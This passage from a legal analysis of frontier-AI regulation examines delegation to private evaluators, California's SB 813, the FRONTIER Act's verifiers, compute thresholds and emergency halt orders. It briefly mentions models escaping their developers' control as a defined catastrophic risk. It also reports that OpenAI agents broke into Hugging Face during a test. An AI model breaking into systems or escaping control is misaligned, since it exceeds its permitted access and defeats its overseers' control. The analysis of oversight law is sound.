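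Order 4 resembles that arrangement in form, but the outside bodies in the court's examples were state, local or tribal governments, which have their own responsibilities for the places concerned and answer to voters. A private evaluator has no such responsibilities or electorate. Section 5 would supply the authority that the FCC lacked, so the company would then rely on *Carter Coal*. Under current case law the company should win, because no official can allow the release of a model that the evaluator has failed.

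Congress can let an agency give private parties more than an advisory role if the agency can take the power back. Aviation law, for example, lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate inspections and the issuing of safety certificates to qualified private persons. The agency may withdraw the delegation at any time for any reason, and anyone affected may ask it to reconsider what the private person did.

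Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed the FAA as a model for regulating frontier AI in a June 2026 essay. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California legislative analysis, quotes him as wanting mandatory third-party tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with power to block a release. The FAA had left much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and investigators later found that the FAA's engineers had not fully understood the software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA could legally have overruled Boeing's employees, but that power is useful only if officials understand enough to know when to use it.

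### Brussels and the scrap metal fund

EU law is stricter about delegating to outsiders. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise expensive imported scrap and let two private-law bodies run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) the Court of Justice annulled the decision imposing it.

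The judges objected that the two bodies were not bound by the High Authority's duties, such as giving reasons. They also held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise. If it passes on wide discretion, the delegate's policy choices replace its own. Order 4 would fail that test unless it set out in some detail what a model must do to earn a certificate.

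The Court applied the *Meroni* rule less strictly in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12, 2014). The EU had given its securities agency, ESMA, the power to ban short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Britain argued that deciding when to ban a whole kind of trade involved the sort of discretion that *Meroni* forbids delegating.

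Britain lost because the legislature had attached conditions to ESMA's power. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to orderly markets or financial stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It had to weigh specified effects and consult other bodies, and a ban lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it. ESMA was also an EU agency that the legislature had created, unlike the scrap bodies.

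The ruling suggests that Parliament and the Council could lawfully create a version of Order 5 that lets an EU agency halt training, if they wrote equally tight conditions into the Act. They could not give the same power to a private company, or to an agency free to use it whenever it sees fit.

### Standards and codes under the AI Act

The EU AI Act relies heavily on standards written by private bodies. For high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, the Commission asks the European standards bodies, which are private associations, to draft harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers.

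A company challenging this under *Meroni* would argue that such a standard settles political choices, for instance how much more often a recruitment tool may wrongly reject women than men. The Commission can answer that no firm has to follow a standard, and that a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission accepts it. In *James Elliott* (2016), a case about building materials, the Court of Justice stressed the Commission's control when it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

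Those answers are legally sound but weaker in practice, because a small firm that departs from the standard must persuade the authorities that its own method is as good. Most small firms will buy the standard and follow it.

The code of practice for general-purpose models works in a similar way. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025 and then endorsed it as adequate. A provider that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its duties, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must show this by other means. The experts could not fine anyone or keep a model off the market, so an objection based on *Meroni* is weak.

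The Act does contain a requirement very close to Order 4. Some biometric systems will need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private testing company, before anyone may sell them. This differs from Order 4 in three ways that probably make it lawful. Parliament and the Council imposed the requirement themselves, specified what the system must achieve, and required an appeal against a refusal. The developer can also normally choose among several notified bodies, so one company's grudge or backlog is less likely to keep a product off the market.

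### Quotas set by a treaty body

Countries that agreed to limit AI training might set up an international body to fix each country's share every year. An American statute could then provide that licensees' quotas are "whatever the international body decides". The main authority on such a clause is *NRDC v. EPA* (D.C. Circuit, 2006), another chemicals case.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to stop producing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005. It allowed exemptions for "critical uses" if the member countries agreed to them. They agreed on exemptions for the United States and adopted conditions about using up old stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA for letting firms produce more of the pesticide than those decisions permitted.

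The court held that the countries' decisions were not law that an American judge could enforce. If they were, Congress would have let an international body make American law, which the judges thought raised serious constitutional problems. They avoided those problems by reading the decisions as political commitments, which the US government could choose whether to honour. The court left open whether Congress could ever give a treaty body such power, but it would not assume that Congress had done so.

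A compute treaty would raise the issue more directly, because the statute would expressly make the body's number binding and a judge would have to face the constitutional question. Officials of a foreign-led body are even less accountable to American voters than a private evaluator is, and the President cannot dismiss them. The government would reply that the Senate had approved the treaty, that Congress had passed the statute, and that judges give more latitude in foreign affairs, as Justice Kavanaugh emphasised in the 2025 case.

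Drug law contains a safer design. When a treaty obliges the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General must issue an order controlling it but chooses the most appropriate American schedule. An AI Act could likewise require the regulator to start proceedings when the treaty body publishes a new figure, and to adopt a quota that meets the country's obligations unless it finds that doing so would endanger the public. An American official would then set the binding quota and have to explain it.

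Other countries are more relaxed about giving decisions to international bodies. Britain's Parliament gave effect to European rules for nearly half a century without voting on each one. Article 24 of Germany's Basic Law lets the federation transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by statute, so the federal legislature could give a treaty body a power that Article 80 would stop it from giving to a domestic regulator. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Sevince* (1990) that decisions of a joint EU–Turkey council could form part of EU law, and that individuals could rely on them. Ireland is stricter. In *Crotty* (1987) its Supreme Court stopped the government from ratifying, without a referendum, a European treaty that would have restricted the country's freedom in foreign policy.

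### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It makes California the first American state with a framework for outside bodies that assess AI safety, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The law calls these bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs), as does the FRONTIER Act bill.

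The law gives independent verification organisations (IVOs) no power over anybody. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to choose IVOs and when to suspend them. No developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the developers it assesses market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The judge or jury still decides, so there is no delegation to the IVO to challenge.

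Earlier drafts went much further. The official summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each would have certified models under its own plan and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

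That presumption would have been an awkward case. The certificate would not strictly have decided anything, because the victim could still have won, but a private body the victim had never dealt with would have made the claim harder to prove.

California's courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that depend on outsiders' choices. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court allowed the city of Alhambra to tie its firefighters' pay to the average in the city and county of Los Angeles. Alhambra had made the policy choice itself, and Los Angeles had a strong incentive not to overpay its own staff. By contrast, a certifier chosen and paid by its clients has much less reason to be strict.

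As of June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write the standards, which outside experts could propose, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature then dropped the commission, and the signed law only requires the agency to find and consider existing standards when it draws up criteria for IVOs. A companion law signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

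California could still face a delegation problem if a future Act made it illegal to deploy a model without a favourable report from a designated IVO, because the voluntary scheme would then work like Order 4.

### The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would make outside assessment compulsory for the richest developers. A developer would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security if, over three years, its group has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development.

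An IVO helps to define its own role by submitting, when it applies for a licence, a plan that sets out its tests, how it will prescribe corrective action, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before granting the licence, and must also issue minimum requirements for assessments. She must revoke the licence if, among other things, technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete.

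An assessment then follows a timetable:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least every 6 months | The IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary, with any corrective actions it recommends |
| Within 14 days | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do |
| Within 7 more days | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
| Within 30 days of the report | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion |

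A developer that misses a step risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. The IVO may report violations of the bill to the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary can then issue an emergency order.

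On these provisions the IVO advises and officials decide, so the scheme should survive a *Carter Coal* challenge. Three features could still cause trouble.

The Under Secretary must make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Developers do not hold licences under the bill, so these rules may apply only to the IVOs. But if she used them to make developers follow whatever an IVO recommended, a private company would be giving binding orders. She could avoid this by adopting each recommendation herself, with reasons, before it became compulsory.

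The bill's central test requires an IVO to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is closer to making policy than anything the FCC's administrator does. Unlike the carriers, the developer also has no right to have the agency review the private body's decision afresh. The Under Secretary may order another assessment to check the findings, but the bill does not require her to do so at the developer's request. Giving developers that right would add little burden and would bring the scheme closer to the one the Supreme Court approved.

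The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits if a catastrophic risk they assessed comes true. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its duties and the Under Secretary's rules cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

Immunity does not turn advice into a decision, so it should not change the constitutional answer. It removes one reason for an IVO to be careful, but the IVO still risks losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that wants to stay in business will therefore recommend many measures. That is tolerable while the developer can refuse them,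 but would be expensive if the Under Secretary made them all compulsory.

### Order 4 rewritten

The regulator can keep almost everything it wanted from Order 4 by taking the final decision back:

1. A licensee may not deploy a new model until the regulator has approved the deployment in writing.
2. The licensee must submit a test report from any evaluator on the regulator's published list.
3. The evaluator must use the test methods in the edition that the regulator has published, may have no financial interest in the licensee or its competitors, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.
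4. The licensee may answer the report within 14 days.
5. The regulator must decide within 45 days whether deployment would endanger the public, and must give reasons. It may approve a model that the evaluator has failed and refuse one that the evaluator has passed.
6. If no listed evaluator will test the model within 60 days, the regulator must arrange a test itself.

The fifth clause serves the same purpose as "express consent" in the London licence. It lets the regulator approve a model that the evaluator failed or reject one that it passed, although only the first power is needed to remove the evaluator's veto. The duty to give reasons also makes it easier to detect a regulator that adopts the evaluator's results automatically, because identical reasons for twenty different models would look bad in court.

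The third clause fixes the edition of the test methods because otherwise whoever updates them could quietly change the law. American agencies face the same limit when they write private standards into federal rules, since the approval covers only the edition they adopted.

The clauses deliberately omit any rule that a model is approved if the regulator misses its deadline. Under such a rule, if the regulator did nothing after a favourable report, the model would go on the market without any official having considered it. The FCC's "deemed approved" clause survived only because the commission had already made its decision. The drawback of omitting the rule is that a slow regulator could keep a model off the market for months, and the licensee would have to ask a court to order a decision.

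| | Order 4 as made | Order 4 as rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Void, unless the regulator properly authorised the evaluator under section 5 | Valid |
| United States | Probably void, because no official can overrule the evaluator | Valid, if the regulator can give reasons for each decision |
| EU | Void, unless the order spelled out what earns a certificate | Much safer, because the evaluator has no discretion to bind anyone |

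The rewritten order no longer needs section 5, because the regulator is using its own power and buying evidence. It can rest on section 2, which lets the regulator attach conditions, and this avoids the question of whether a new requirement "varies" an old one. The order does need the added sentence about protecting the public from death or serious injury, because otherwise the regulator would have no lawful standard for deciding that an evaluator was wrong.

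The regulator would also need staff who can understand the reports. If twelve licensees each released a model every two months, it would have to make 72 decisions a year, each based on a long technical report by people who know more than it does. If it cannot hire enough engineers to question the reports, it could pay a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of the tests. The FRONTIER Act bill would similarly let the Under Secretary order fresh assessments to check an IVO's findings.

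## The FRONTIER Act's powers and a redrafted licensing clause

Section 4 of the example Act gives one regulator a sweeping power to vary. The FRONTIER Act bill divides a similar job between two officials. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation, and the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model by emergency order. Both powers are much narrower than the section 4 power, and the Under Secretary's is probably too narrow to serve its purpose.

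### Where the bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The version Trahan summarised on 19 November would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which noted ten days later that the full text had not appeared. Lau and colleagues,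 citing Politico, add that she may go ahead without Obernolte and wants audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the two powers, so the July text is the best guide to them. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The bill licenses the independent verification organisations that assess developers, but nobody needs a licence to train or release a model. It does have a filing requirement that resembles a licence. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a statement of its owners, offices and contacts and paid a fee. The penalty is $10,000 a day. China's filing duty works in practice as an approval, but the American bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

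### A threshold that can only rise

The text introduced in the House of Representatives defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers owe further duties once their revenue and AI spending pass certain thresholds. Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary "by regulation increase" any of these thresholds. She must set each one at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to exclude the rest. She must take account of better algorithms and hardware, training costs, inflation and the effect on the firms concerned. She must also review the thresholds at least every two years and publish her conclusion with reasons. A new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after she publishes it in final form, and it affects only later duties.

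The criteria could justify raising or lowering the threshold, but she can only raise it. This limit is a greater problem because the FRONTIER Act bill targets models that could contribute to a disaster, and better algorithms let developers build such models with less compute. The main technical trend she must consider is therefore a reason to lower the threshold. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, targets models that match the best ones, so its threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow.

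She could still justify an increase in some cases. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with building weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". If free models already provided the same help, she might argue that a new model adds no risk. But a nearby exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that information from another AI model doesn't count as publicly available.

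She might also be unable to reverse a mistaken increase. Suppose she raises the threshold to 10^27 operations and a model trained with 3 x 10^26 then turns out to be dangerous. American agencies can normally repeal their own rules, and repeal would bring back the figure in the Act. A developer would object that going from 10^27 to 10^26 is not an increase. The argument for repeal is probably stronger, because repeal restores the figure Congress chose, but including the words "or reverse an earlier increase" in the Act would have avoided the dispute.

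The sponsors may have wanted the limit. Raising a threshold relieves firms, while lowering it exposes new ones to penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the limit assures small developers that only Congress can do that. The 180-day delay is harder to explain. Transition periods usually protect firms from new burdens, but this one makes a firm that no longer needs regulating comply for another six months. The delay does give the Secretary and Congress time to object.

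### References to sections that do not exist

Section 3(f) refers to the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but the definitions in section 2 are numbered. An earlier draft presumably used letters, since l is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is "frontier model". Likewise, k, o and v match the eleventh, fifteenth and twenty-second definitions, which cover the three classes of developer.

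American courts correct drafting errors like this if the intended meaning is plain. In *U.S. National Bank of Oregon* (1993), the Supreme Court read a 1916 banking Act as if Congress had put its quotation marks in the right place. A developer could not escape the bill by arguing that subsection (l) doesn't exist, especially since the definition of a frontier model contains the number itself.

A second slip is that the Under Secretary must consider how a change would affect "the entities subject to sections 5 and 6", when the drafters probably meant sections 4 and 5. Section 4 contains the duties that every frontier developer owes, whereas section 5 covers only the richest developers and their verifiers, and section 6 only makes duties cumulative. On a literal reading, the Under Secretary need not consider smaller developers, who have most to gain from an increase. She could avoid the problem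 by considering everyone the change would affect.

### Halting a model

Section 8 of the bill lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk fairly exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

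The procedure goes like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which binds the developer at once. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing.
3. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. He has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
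4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
5. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, but only on a written finding that sets out the facts and his reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. He can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as he likes, if he makes a fresh finding each time.

A developer that breaks an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Until there is a final order, courts may review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary halts a model for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, the developer may never get a court to rule on whether the evidence was good enough. The bill partly offsets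 this by forbidding a second provisional order on substantially the same facts.

The 10^26 threshold also limits section 8, because the Secretary can halt only a frontier model. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, the Secretary would lose the power to halt models between the two figures. Section 8 is the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule would not protect models below the threshold, so officials worried about one of them could turn to other laws, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June. A developer no longer covered by the bill would lose the hearing and the time limits along with its duties.

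### The two powers and the earlier limits

| Limit | Section 3(f), raising a threshold | Section 8, emergency orders |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the legislature | An aim and a list of factors | A defined danger and a written finding |
| Meaning of the power | "Increase" is clear | Suspension is express |
| Form | Regulation, after public comment | Order to a named developer |
| Protection for firms | 180 days, future duties only | Notice if time allows, then a hearing |
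| Who decides | The Under Secretary | The Secretary |
| Role of outsiders | None | Verifiers may only refer a case |

Both powers should pass the intelligible principle test easily. Section 8 comes close to what Justice Gorsuch would accept, though judging the likelihood of a disaster involves more than finding facts. The major questions doctrine should not be an obstacle either, because the bill expressly provides for the power to suspend training.

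The FRONTIER Act's powers would get a more mixed reception in Europe. An EU version of section 3(f) would need a time limit and would have to give the power to the Commission. Germany would require parliament to give the power to a minister first. The EU's Court of Justice would probably accept section 8 more readily, which resembles the short-selling power it upheld in 2014, including the renewable three-month term. A British committee would object that ministers could change a figure in an Act without a vote, but would worry less about a change that only lightens burdens.

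Neither power would authorise Order 5, the six-month halt for every licensee. Each emergency order must identify a developer and describe the acts that create the danger, so the Secretary would need evidence about every firm he stopped, not just a general fear that the industry was moving too fast.

The hearing is the weakest part of section 8. The Secretary who made the order also decides whether it was justified. He may appoint a hearing officer, but that officer works for him. British energy companies, by contrast, appeal to a separate competition authority.

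### An Under Secretary whom the Senate never sees

The bill creates the new Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, which leaves the appointment to the Secretary of Commerce alone. The President appoints the department's other Under Secretaries with the Senate's consent. Under the Appointments Clause, the Secretary can make this appointment alone only if the new Under Secretary is an inferior officer working under supervision.

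A developer would argue that she is not. She would write binding regulations for the whole industry and license its verifiers, and the bill does not provide for the Secretary to review her decisions. Section 8, by contrast, gives the Secretary final authority over emergency orders and does not require her agreement. The developer would argue that Congress would have used the same words in section 3 if it had meant him to have final authority there too.

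The Secretary could reply that he can dismiss her, since the bill gives her no fixed term or protection from removal. He would also have 180 days to stop a threshold increase before it took effect. In the 2025 case about the health panel, the Supreme Court relied on similar facts to hold that volunteer experts were inferior officers, so the appointment would probably survive. If it did not, the most likely remedy would be review by a superior, as it was for the patent judges. The sponsors could remove the doubt by making her regulations "subject to review by the Secretary".

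Even if omitting a confirmation hearing is lawful, senators would have no chance to question the person who decides which models are dangerous enough to regulate. The bill also gives her 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, but appropriates no money for her office.

### The argument from speed

Obernolte said that Congress must make sure the regulatory framework "keeps pace" with AI without undermining innovation, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Supporters of much wider powers start from the same concern:

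1. The compute needed to build a dangerous model falls quickly, and developers find ways to improve models that a count of training operations misses.
2. Congress usually takes longer to amend an Act than a threshold takes to go out of date.
3. Nobody drafting the Act can predict which figure or definition will need changing.
4. If the regulator lacks the necessary power, dangerous models stay outside the law until Congress acts.
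5. Courts and Congress can undo an order that was too strict, but nobody can undo a disaster.
6. The Act should therefore give the regulator a wide power.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft on 4 June and divided it among several bills. By mid-September, eleven of the bills had cleared a committee but none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte told a broadband industry conference that the process was "frustratingly slow", as Saxena reported.

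The first premise depends on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. A sixfold yearly gain is slightly faster than a five-month halving time implies. The table also includes the nine-month halving time used for the example Act so far.

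| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years for what took 10^26 | When 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (halving every nine months) | 1.6 x 10^25 | About 30 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 x 10^25 | About 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 x 10^24 | About 15 months |

In every row, by the first two-yearly review, a developer could build a model that the FRONTIER Act bill once covered and owe nothing under the bill. The Under Secretary could describe the problem in her published conclusion but could not fix it.

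A rival bill supports the third premise. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill would apparently not have covered the incident that prompted it.

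### Abuse, capture and certainty

The fifth premise is the weakest. Congress would find it hard to take back a wide power, because the President can veto an Act that removes it. After *Slaughter*, the President can also dismiss the officials who hold the power, so he could use a threshold or quota to punish one company and favour another. A court could quash the order months later, but a developer that had missed a product cycle would not recover its customers.

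Industry can also capture a wide power. Established developers know more about training than the regulator does, and they would lobby for a threshold that exempted their own smaller models or for conditions that new competitors could not afford. A narrow power gives them less to lobby for, but section 3(f) is narrow in an unhelpful way, because firms can lobby only for an increase, which the Under Secretary might not be able to reverse.

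Developers also need to know the rules before they commit money, because a large training run takes months and firms have to order the chips long before it starts. If the regulator could change any figure by any amount, a cautious firm would have to plan for the worst one. Wide wording is also risky for the regulator. If a court held section 4 void, the regulator would be left with the original 10^26 and no way to change it, which supporters of fast rule changes most want to avoid.

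These objections do not refute the third premise, and the kill switch bill shows that drafters do miss things. But the argument wrongly treats a wide power and a fast one as the same thing. Under section 8 the Secretary could stop a model the same day, but only for one kind of danger. Congress can make a power fast by allowing action before a hearing, and keep it narrow by defining what justifies the action. Congress still needs a way to vote quickly on changes that nobody predicted.

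### Two Californian answers

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency raise or lower the 10^26 threshold. A year later the state passed SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 uses the same threshold. A state department can recommend a new definition each year, but only the legislature can enact it.

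A delegation challenge to a recommendation is unlikely to succeed, and a developer in California can read its threshold in the statute. But if legislators ignore the annual report, the threshold becomes outdated in the way the table shows. The report at least makes their inaction visible, a safeguard SB 1047 would not have needed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act as introduced was aimed at SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, so it would have replaced a threshold that the legislature can lower with one that an official can only raise.

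### Section 4 rewritten

A better section 4 would let the regulator move the threshold both ways within limits and give it a separate power for emergencies. It might read:

1. The regulator may vary the threshold, a licence condition or a quota only as far as is requisite to protect the public from death or serious injury caused by AI models.
2. The threshold must cover models as dangerous as those that took 10^26 operations to train when this Act passed, and as few others as practicable. The regulator must consider better algorithms, computing power that models use after training, and the cost to developers.
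3. The threshold must stay between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Quotas must stay between 10^27 and 10^28 operations a year and be at least twice the threshold. A figure outside these limits, or a measure other than training operations, has no effect until Congress approves it by joint resolution.
4. The regulator must act by regulation, after public comment, if it changes the threshold, the method of counting operations, or the terms of more than one licence. It may change one licensee's condition or quota by written order, with reasons and evidence about that licensee.
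5. The board decides by a majority of all its members. It may authorise staff to vary licence conditions, but not the threshold or a quota. Section 5 does not allow anyone outside the regulator to exercise these powers.
6. A change takes effect at least 56 days after publication. A developer that a lower threshold brings under this Act may continue its existing training and deployment if it applies for a licence within 90 days, until the regulator decides.
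7. If the board finds in writing that a licensee's training or model presents an imminent danger to life, it may suspend either by order at once, despite paragraphs 3, 4 and 6. The chief executive may do so for up to 72 hours. A board order lapses after 60 days, and the board may renew it on a fresh finding, up to 180 days in all.
8. The regulator must review the threshold every year and publish its evidence. Paragraphs 1 to 6 expire after five years, but regulations already made remain in force.

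Quota cuts would also need the transition rules drafted for Order 3, which let a firm finish a run it has already declared.

| Part | What it answers | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and criteria (1, 2) | Missing guidance, and which way the number should move | Time to gather evidence |
| Limits (3) | Doubts about "vary", and choices too important to delegate | Nothing inside the range, possibly years outside it |
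| Form (4) | Rules disguised as letters, and hidden changes to the count | About four months for a regulation |
| Decision-maker (5) | The wrong signature, and private vetoes | A board meeting |
| Transition (6) | Sudden illegality for firms that relied on the old figure | 56 days |
| Emergency halt (7) | The argument from speed | Nothing |
| Review and expiry (8) | Neglected thresholds and permanent powers | Nothing until Congress has to renew the power |

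The second paragraph requires the regulator to follow danger rather than the size of the largest runs. The original section 4 failed because it left that question open. Order 2 becomes lawful once the evidence shows that models trained with 10^25 operations are as dangerous as the original 10^26 ones. Order 1 is possible only if models have become safer at a given level of compute. Order 3 is just inside the limits because 10^27 is the lowest quota allowed. The regulator would have to make the rewritten Order 4 under section 2.

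Order 5 becomes much harder, because the board could halt every licensee only by finding that each one presented an imminent danger, which might happen if they all used the same faulty training method. Anyone who thinks a precautionary pause is justified would have to persuade Congress. That is a loss for people who expect the danger to become clear only when it is too late, but an industry-wide pause is the decision that courts are least likely to leave to a regulator.

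An ordinary change to a threshold would take about six months if the regulator allowed 60 days for comments, took another 60 to answer them and then waited 56 days. At the rates in the two faster rows above, efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in that time. The regulator should therefore choose a threshold that will be right when the regulation takes effect, and explain its forecast.

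The clause's main weakness is its lower limit of 10^25. On the estimates above, that limit would be too high after 15 to 30 months, and the regulator could not go below it without a joint resolution. A limit of 10^24 would last roughly two and a half to five years, but it would let officials extend a ban on unlicensed training to developers using a hundredth of the compute threshold that Congress chose. Congress could reduce the risk of delay by requiring a vote within, say, 60 days of any proposal to go below the limit. However, either chamber can change its own procedures, so the deadline would not guarantee a vote.
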